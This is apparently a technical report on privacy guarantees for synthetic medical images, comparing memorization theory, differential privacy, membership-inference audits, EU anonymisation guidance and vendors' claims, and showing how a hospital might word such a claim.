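Several groups have derived exact conditions under which a model copies its training images. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, study a model that computes each pixel from restricted information, such as a small patch of the noisy picture around it. The model calculates how likely each training image is to have produced the patch, then averages the images' values at that pixel, weighted by those probabilities. If the patch could have come from many images, the result is a blend. Different parts of the picture can also draw on different images.

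A patch-based model provably memorizes when the mutual information between the patch and the image exceeds the natural logarithm of the number of training images. That limit is 6.9 for 1,000 images and 11.5 for 100,000. The patch-based model predicted the individual pictures that real networks generated early in training with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Real networks trained on two sets with no image in common also produced nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise.

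This last result resembles the comparison in DP, but it concerns typical pictures, whereas DP covers every possible outcome. It is therefore not a stronger guarantee, even though the researchers replaced every training image and the pictures hardly changed. Mutual information is an average too. Suppose Alice's X-ray is the only one of 100,000 with a certain implant. At low noise, a patch that shows the implant can only have come from her X-ray, so the model gives her image nearly all the weight and reproduces that part of her scan. This can happen even when the average information in a patch is far below 11.5. The rest of the chest in the generated picture might come from other patients, in which case a search for whole-image copies would miss the copied part.

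*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) predicts the model size at which memorization takes over. It compares the training loss of a model that has learned the true distribution with that of a model that has memorized as many images as its size allows, and predicts that training will favour whichever has the lower loss. The prediction closely matched experiments on artificial data, drawn from a mixture of bell curves with equal weights. If each bell curve represents a group, a dataset of 100,000 images from 100 groups would have about 1,000 images per group, so it would contain none of the images in Feldman's argument that are the only example of their group.

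Bonnaire and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes that the data follow a single bell curve and uses a simplified network, although their experiments used photographs of faces. Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, allow a more realistic distribution, in which the images fill a smooth curved surface with few dimensions. They prove that a roughly trained model can learn the shape of this surface before it learns how the images are distributed over it. The images it generates then fall on the surface, including in the gaps between training images, so they can be both realistic and new.

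This claim assumes that the images lie on a connected surface with a single dimension, and that their density stays above a fixed minimum everywhere on it. Brown and colleagues estimated different dimensions for different classes of photographs, which is evidence against a single dimension. The minimum density is the larger problem for a hospital, because the density is almost zero around an image of a patient with a unique implant.

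## Which standard do regulators and data holders apply, and what should a claim state?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to an anonymous image generator. But a generator counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every patient in the training set, including the unusual patients whom the distributional theories exclude, such as one with a unique implant.

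| Standard | What it protects | Against whom | What it assumes | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization metric | Training images, from reappearing in the pictures checked | Someone who only looks through the pictures | The measure and threshold catch copies, and later pictures come from the same prompts and settings | A near-copy that the search missed, or one from an untested prompt |
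| Membership-inference audit | The membership of the images tested | The attacks the auditor ran, with the same access | The held-out images come from the same source, and nobody has a better attack | A stronger attack, or success against a patient outside the test |
| Distributional guarantee | Records on average, or records typical of the stated distribution | Someone whose prior knowledge stays within a stated limit | The records are independent, and their distribution belongs to the stated class | Repeat scans, relatives or outliers that the class excludes, or a leak of other patients' records |
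| Differential privacy (DP) | Each record, by limiting its effect on every possible outcome | Anyone, even with the weights and all the other records | The proof and code are correct, and the accounting covers everything computed from the raw images | An attack that succeeds more often than ε and δ allow, or an error in the proof or code |

A DP claim can be refuted because it sets a numerical limit on how often an attack can succeed. At ε = 1, an attack with a 1 per cent false-positive rate can identify Alice at most 2.7 per cent of the time. If an auditor retrains the model many times and such an attack identifies her in 10 per cent of the runs, the proof or the code must be wrong. A hospital's report that it found no near-copies in 10,000 pictures is much harder to refute, because it stays true even if the model later produces a copy.

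### When is a model anonymous in the EU?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to ensure that the EU's national authorities apply the GDPR consistently. In 2024, the Irish authority asked it when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract personal data directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data from queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions apply to every person in the training data and take into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used".

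The hospital has to supply the evidence. If its documentation does not show that it took effective measures, the authority can find the hospital in breach of its duty of accountability. The EDPB wants authorities to consider direct access to the model as well as queries. It accepts that a model open only to employees may need less testing than a public one. It suggests that the hospital document who ran each test, when and how, as well as the ratio of training data to model parameters.

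The Opinion gives DP as an example of a privacy-preserving technique, but neither its presence nor its absence is conclusive. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the test covers. The Opinion's list of attacks includes membership inference, reconstruction and the reproduction of training data, so a near-copy search would address only part of it.

Some models can never qualify as anonymous. The EDPB's example is a generator fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to mimic that voice. By the same reasoning, the adapters that Miao and colleagues trained to draw particular celebrities would presumably count as personal data, whatever their privacy budget.

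### The 2026 draft guidelines

The newest European text is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the Board adopted on 7 July. Public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, so the final wording may differ. Data that meet three criteria are safely anonymous:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single person.
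- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect the data with other data about the same person.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to reach a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person.

Data that fail a criterion may still be anonymous, but the hospital has to analyse them further.

If the hospital can't trace how somebody reached a conclusion about a patient, it can test whether the inference is meaningful by producing the data twice, once from the original dataset and once without that patient's records. A conclusion that works equally well both times comes from the population and does not count against the hospital. This test compares neighbouring datasets, with the patient as the unit of privacy. The EDPB defines a record as everything in the data known to relate to the same person, which can include every photograph of one face.

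The rule is still weaker than DP. It sets no ε, covers particular conclusions instead of every possible outcome, and starts from the hospital's actual dataset. That makes it closer to the leave-one-out score and per-instance privacy.

The rule would catch the leak through Alice's implant. If the training images came from an HIV clinic, synthetic X-rays showing the implant would reveal that she was a patient there. Nobody could infer this from a release made without her X-ray, so the release fails No Inference, even though a near-copy search would find nothing.

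An attack can succeed even if it works on only one person in a large dataset, but the attacker must be able to tell which person that is. In the EDPB's example, someone infers the salaries of a company's staff and gets one right but cannot tell which one, so the attack does not count. This supports measuring membership inference at a low false-positive rate, where the attacker can be confident about the few people identified.

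The law is more lenient than DP about the attacker. For example, a research institute keeps a table of patient data under strong security. It leaves people who know the patients personally out of its assessment because it judges that a leaked table would be extremely unlikely to reach them. A hospital that publishes images on the web could not reasonably leave them out. The hospital also could not rely on a contract alone to stop recipients from identifying patients, because the EDPB treats contracts only as a supplement to technical measures.

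The European standard therefore protects every individual, as DP does, but only against realistic attackers, as many distributional guarantees do. DP at a small ε, with the patient as the unit, is stricter than this standard in most respects. A guarantee that averages over patients can hold even when one patient is exposed, and that one exposure makes the whole dataset personal data. The EDPB does not require DP, but a similarity search alone would not meet its tests.

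### Should the hospital test the model or the pictures?

In January 2026, before the draft guidelines, Ganev and De Cristofaro argued that regulators and companies were wrong to focus on individual datasets, as data protection practice still largely does. That approach suited the synthetic data products of 2018 to 2022, which typically used a model to make a single dataset and then discarded the model. Customers now often query the model itself, and testing one batch of its output doesn't show what the next batch will reveal.

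Ganev and De Cristofaro connect attacks on the model to the three risks named in the previous European guidance, a 2014 opinion of the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. To test for singling out, the auditor checks whether the model's behaviour changes noticeably when one person's record is added or removed. To test for linkability, the auditor uses membership inference. To test for inference, the auditor tries to predict a person's unknown attribute from known ones, and checks whether the prediction is better when that person was in the training data. Reconstruction attacks bear on all three risks. Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that differential privacy, properly applied, can reduce these risks enough for a model to count as anonymous, and that similarity tests cannot.

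Ganev and De Cristofaro acknowledge that the attacks are stand-ins for the legal risks, and they set no threshold for how successful an attack may be. Resisting the attacks also does not rule out other ways of identifying someone. Their argument is strongest for published weights and hosted generators. A hospital that releases one folder of pictures and deletes the model gives outsiders only the folder to attack. But the EDPB's comparison with and without a patient's data requires running the training program a second time, so even then the hospital may have to examine the training process as well as the pictures.

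### Guidance in Britain and the United States

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asks whether a competent, motivated intruder with suitable resources could identify someone. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that the ICO suggests using differential privacy with synthetic data to protect outliers, but does not prescribe a technique. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British financial firms, says that distance-based metrics alone do not address every privacy concern. It considers membership inference valuable for finding people whom the data may not protect.

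The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalized guidelines for evaluating differential privacy (DP) claims in March 2025. One example in the guidelines is a software vendor that promises customers that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in their database. The guidelines help buyers judge such promises but do not require anyone to use DP.

Near and Darais argued in the 2023 public draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that the unit of privacy is in many ways more important than ε. Their example is a café that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If each sale is a record, the guarantee hides whether the customer bought one more or one fewer, but not whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. The same problem arises for a patient with dozens of scans when each image is a record.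 Near and Darais recommend protecting all of a person's data together by default. A hospital could do this by keeping at most k scans per patient, although a larger k requires more noise for the same ε.

Near and Darais consider the protection strong in most cases when ε is 1 or less, and less clear when it is between 1 and 20. They also prefer versions of DP, such as Gaussian differential privacy, that don't allow a rare but total failure. When developers convert such a guarantee into ε and δ, they choose the δ. One example in the draft can be written as ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01, or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. A hospital that reports only ε could pick the lower figure, so Near and Darais ask for all the original parameters. Most published work on private image generators uses ε = 10 with one image as the record, which falls short of their advice on both ε and the choice of record.

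### What sellers of synthetic data claimed

Ganev and De Cristofaro collected the public claims of twelve companies. Besides the three usual tests (exact matches, DCR and the ratio of the two closest distances, listed as "distance ratio"), three companies used filters. A similarity filter deletes synthetic records that are too close to training records, and an outlier filter deletes unusual synthetic records.

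| Company | Claims legal compliance | Offers DP | Similarity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gretel | Yes | Yes | Similarity and outlier filters |
| Tonic | Yes | Yes | DCR |
| Mostly AI | Yes | Yes, since November 2024 | Exact matches, DCR, distance ratio |
| Hazy | Yes | Yes | DCR |
| Aindo | Yes | No | Distance ratio |
| DataCebo | No claim listed | No | Exact matches |
| Syntegra | Yes | No | Exact matches, DCR |
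| YData | Yes | Yes | Exact matches, DCR |
| Synthesized | Yes | Yes | Similarity filter |
| Syntho | Yes | No | Exact matches, DCR, distance ratio |
| Replica Analytics | Yes | No | Similarity filter |
| Statice | Yes | Yes | DCR |

Four of the five companies without DP still claimed to comply with privacy laws, although no established standard connects a similarity score to any of those laws. A "yes" for DP in the table means that a company offers it, but some customers may not use it. All twelve companies used at least one similarity check, and the ReconSyn attack showed that scores computed from raw records can undo the protection of a model trained with DP. The table covers products for tabular data as of 2025. Ganev also works for SAS, which bought Hazy, one of the twelve companies, in November 2024.

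*Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Gretel, describes the lack of standards and a grading scheme for simulated membership attacks. A dataset is "Poor", the lowest grade, when the attack's precision (the share of its positive guesses that are right) and its accuracy are both at least 0.8. Suppose an attack identifies 20 per cent of training records and never flags an outsider, much like the one Yao and colleagues ran against diffusion models. In a balanced test its precision is 1 but its accuracy is only 0.6, so the dataset does not receive the lowest grade even though the attack identifies a fifth of the people in it as members with near certainty. The overall grade is an average over many simulations, which can hide exposed individuals further.

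### What the 2025 expert panel agreed

Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, asked thirteen privacy experts to score statements anonymously. After each round, the experts saw how the others had voted and could change their scores. After three rounds, they reached stable agreement on ten of eleven statements, including that nobody should use similarity metrics on their own to report privacy. The panel preferred measures of membership and attribute disclosure, calculated for all records and over several synthetic datasets from the same model. For attribute disclosure, it endorsed a comparison with people outside the training data.

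The experts remained uncertain where to set the limit. The proposed limit for membership disclosure was 0.2 on a scale that measures how much better an attacker does than guessing. A hospital that adopts this figure should say it is a convention.

The panel also agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to 0, and that synthetic data made with DP need the same tests as other synthetic data. Testing is sensible because an audit can find errors in the code. The judgement on ε seems too strong, because a value such as 8 gives little protection against membership inference but can still make reconstruction very unlikely. A hospital can make a large ε meaningful by stating which attack it limits and by how much. The panel considered only tabular data, and Pilgram and colleagues recruited it largely through one journal and one conference on statistical privacy, so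 it may not represent researchers who work on DP or images.

### One claim, written three ways

The claim "Our synthetic scans contain no patient data" could mean that no synthetic scan is a copy of a real one, that nobody can tell who was in the training set, or only that the files carry no names. It is also unclear whether the claim covers the generator as well as the scans.

As a DP claim, it might read:

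> The training program satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁷, and all of a patient's scans together count as one record. This guarantee holds even if an attacker has the weights and every other patient's scans. If the attack wrongly flags 1 per cent of people outside the collection, its chance of correctly flagging any given patient is at most 7.4 per cent. The accounting assumes that the program picks patients at random for each training step, which our code does. It covers everything we have published from these scans.

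This version needs no assumption about the patients, and it covers the generated images as well as the model's weights. It does not guarantee that a relative's scan reveals nothing about Alice, or that the model hides facts about the whole collection. Image quality would also be uncertain, because the main benchmark of private image generators evaluates them when they protect single images, which is easier than protecting all of a patient's scans.

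A distributional claim could use the bound that Lin and colleagues proved for GANs:

> We trained a GAN on one X-ray from each patient, and we keep the weights secret. We assume that the patients are independent draws from the population we serve, that the total variation distance between the generator's distribution and the population's is at most 0.1, and that training follows the probability formula in the proof. If these assumptions hold, an attacker who can request unlimited pictures but has no other data can identify, on average, at most 11 per cent of the training images while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of other images.

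The unit is one image, which here is also one patient. The hospital can't confirm the distance of 0.1, but anyone with enough real and generated X-rays can try to disprove it. If a classifier reliably tells the two apart more than 55 per cent of the time, the distance is larger than 0.1 and the claim fails. Even if every assumption holds, Alice could be completely exposed, because the 11 per cent is only an average.

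The hospital could avoid assumptions about the population by choosing a random half of its patients for training, as Xiao and Devadas did with photographs, and adding noise to hide which half it chose. But this would not hide who the candidates were. If they all came from an HIV clinic, an attacker who learned that Alice was a candidate would already know her diagnosis.

The empirical claim is the one most hospitals could make today:

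> We generated 30,000 pictures without prompts, compared each with all 100,000 training scans, and found no matches. In tests, our detector caught about half of degraded copies and 3 per cent of new images of the same person. In November 2026 we also used the model's weights to run a named membership attack on 1,000 randomly chosen training patients and 1,000 held-out patients from the same scanners. It identified 2 per cent of the training patients and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the held-out patients. We have not tested other attacks or other ways of prompting the model.

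The search covers images and the audit covers patients, so the claim has to name both units. The search supports a 95 per cent upper bound of about 2 degraded copies per 10,000 pictures, but only for pictures generated in the same way. The audit provides little evidence about rare patients. If the model completely exposed ten of the 40,000 patients, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 78 per cent chance of including none of them. The claim should also give a date, because the EDPB recommends that holders of anonymized data reassess the risk as attacks improve. A hospital that has published its weights can repeat the test but cannot withdraw the model.
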